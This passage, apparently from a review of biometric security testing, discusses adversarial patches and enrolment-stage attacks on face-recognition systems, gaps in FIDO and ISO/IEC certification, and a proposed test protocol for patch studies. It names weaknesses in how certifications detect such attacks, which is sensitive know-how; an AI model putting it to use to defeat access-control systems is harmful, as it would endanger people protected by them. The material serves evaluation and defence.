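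Wu and colleagues don't report how many combinations of volunteers they tested, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Their method normally selects accomplices who already resemble the insider and each other, but it isn't clear whether they chose the volunteers this way. They also give no results for the same people after the insider enrolled without a patch. They don't report whether a liveness check was running during enrolment, so the results may describe the products' face comparison better than they describe a complete access system.

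A FIDO test would probably miss UniID's attack. The laboratory enrols its test subjects normally and uses attack instruments only afterwards, whereas UniID's accomplices carry no instrument. Accepting them would look like a false accept, but FIDO measures false accepts with ordinary references. The general standard is broader and has a clause on evaluating enrolment. The nearest official test may be NIST's *FATE MORPH*, which evaluates software for detecting photographs that blend several people's faces.

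### Fixed catalogues and new attacks

A fixed catalogue makes a test repeatable, but it also lets vendors know which attacks to prepare for. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to give vendors the recipes for the chosen species well before testing. It revises the catalogue, and added deepfake videos in 2023. But the 2025 list of example species still contains nothing similar to the eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues published in 2016.

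Researchers can test an attack as soon as someone thinks of it, including attacks at stages that certification testers treat as safe. Under the ISO/IEC standard, an error rate above zero proves only that the instrument can work, and a more experienced tester might get a higher rate. According to the standard, results for one set of instruments also may not apply to another, and different laboratories may not be able to reproduce them. A certificate showing 0.00% is therefore no evidence that a product would resist a patch, and it isn't necessarily wrong if a patch study reports a high success rate.

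Patch researchers could adopt much of the standards' counting method without their catalogue. For example, 15 people could each wear a patch for a different target and make ten complete presentations to a commercial system at its normal threshold. ISO/IEC 19795-1 requires testers to record every attempt and to exclude data only for reasons set in advance that don't depend on the scores.

Researchers would also need to test a blank patch to learn whether the pattern was responsible for an attack's success. Certification doesn't require this because a vendor only needs to know whether an attacker gets in. With both patches, the test would have 300 transactions and take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, not counting the time to fit the patches.
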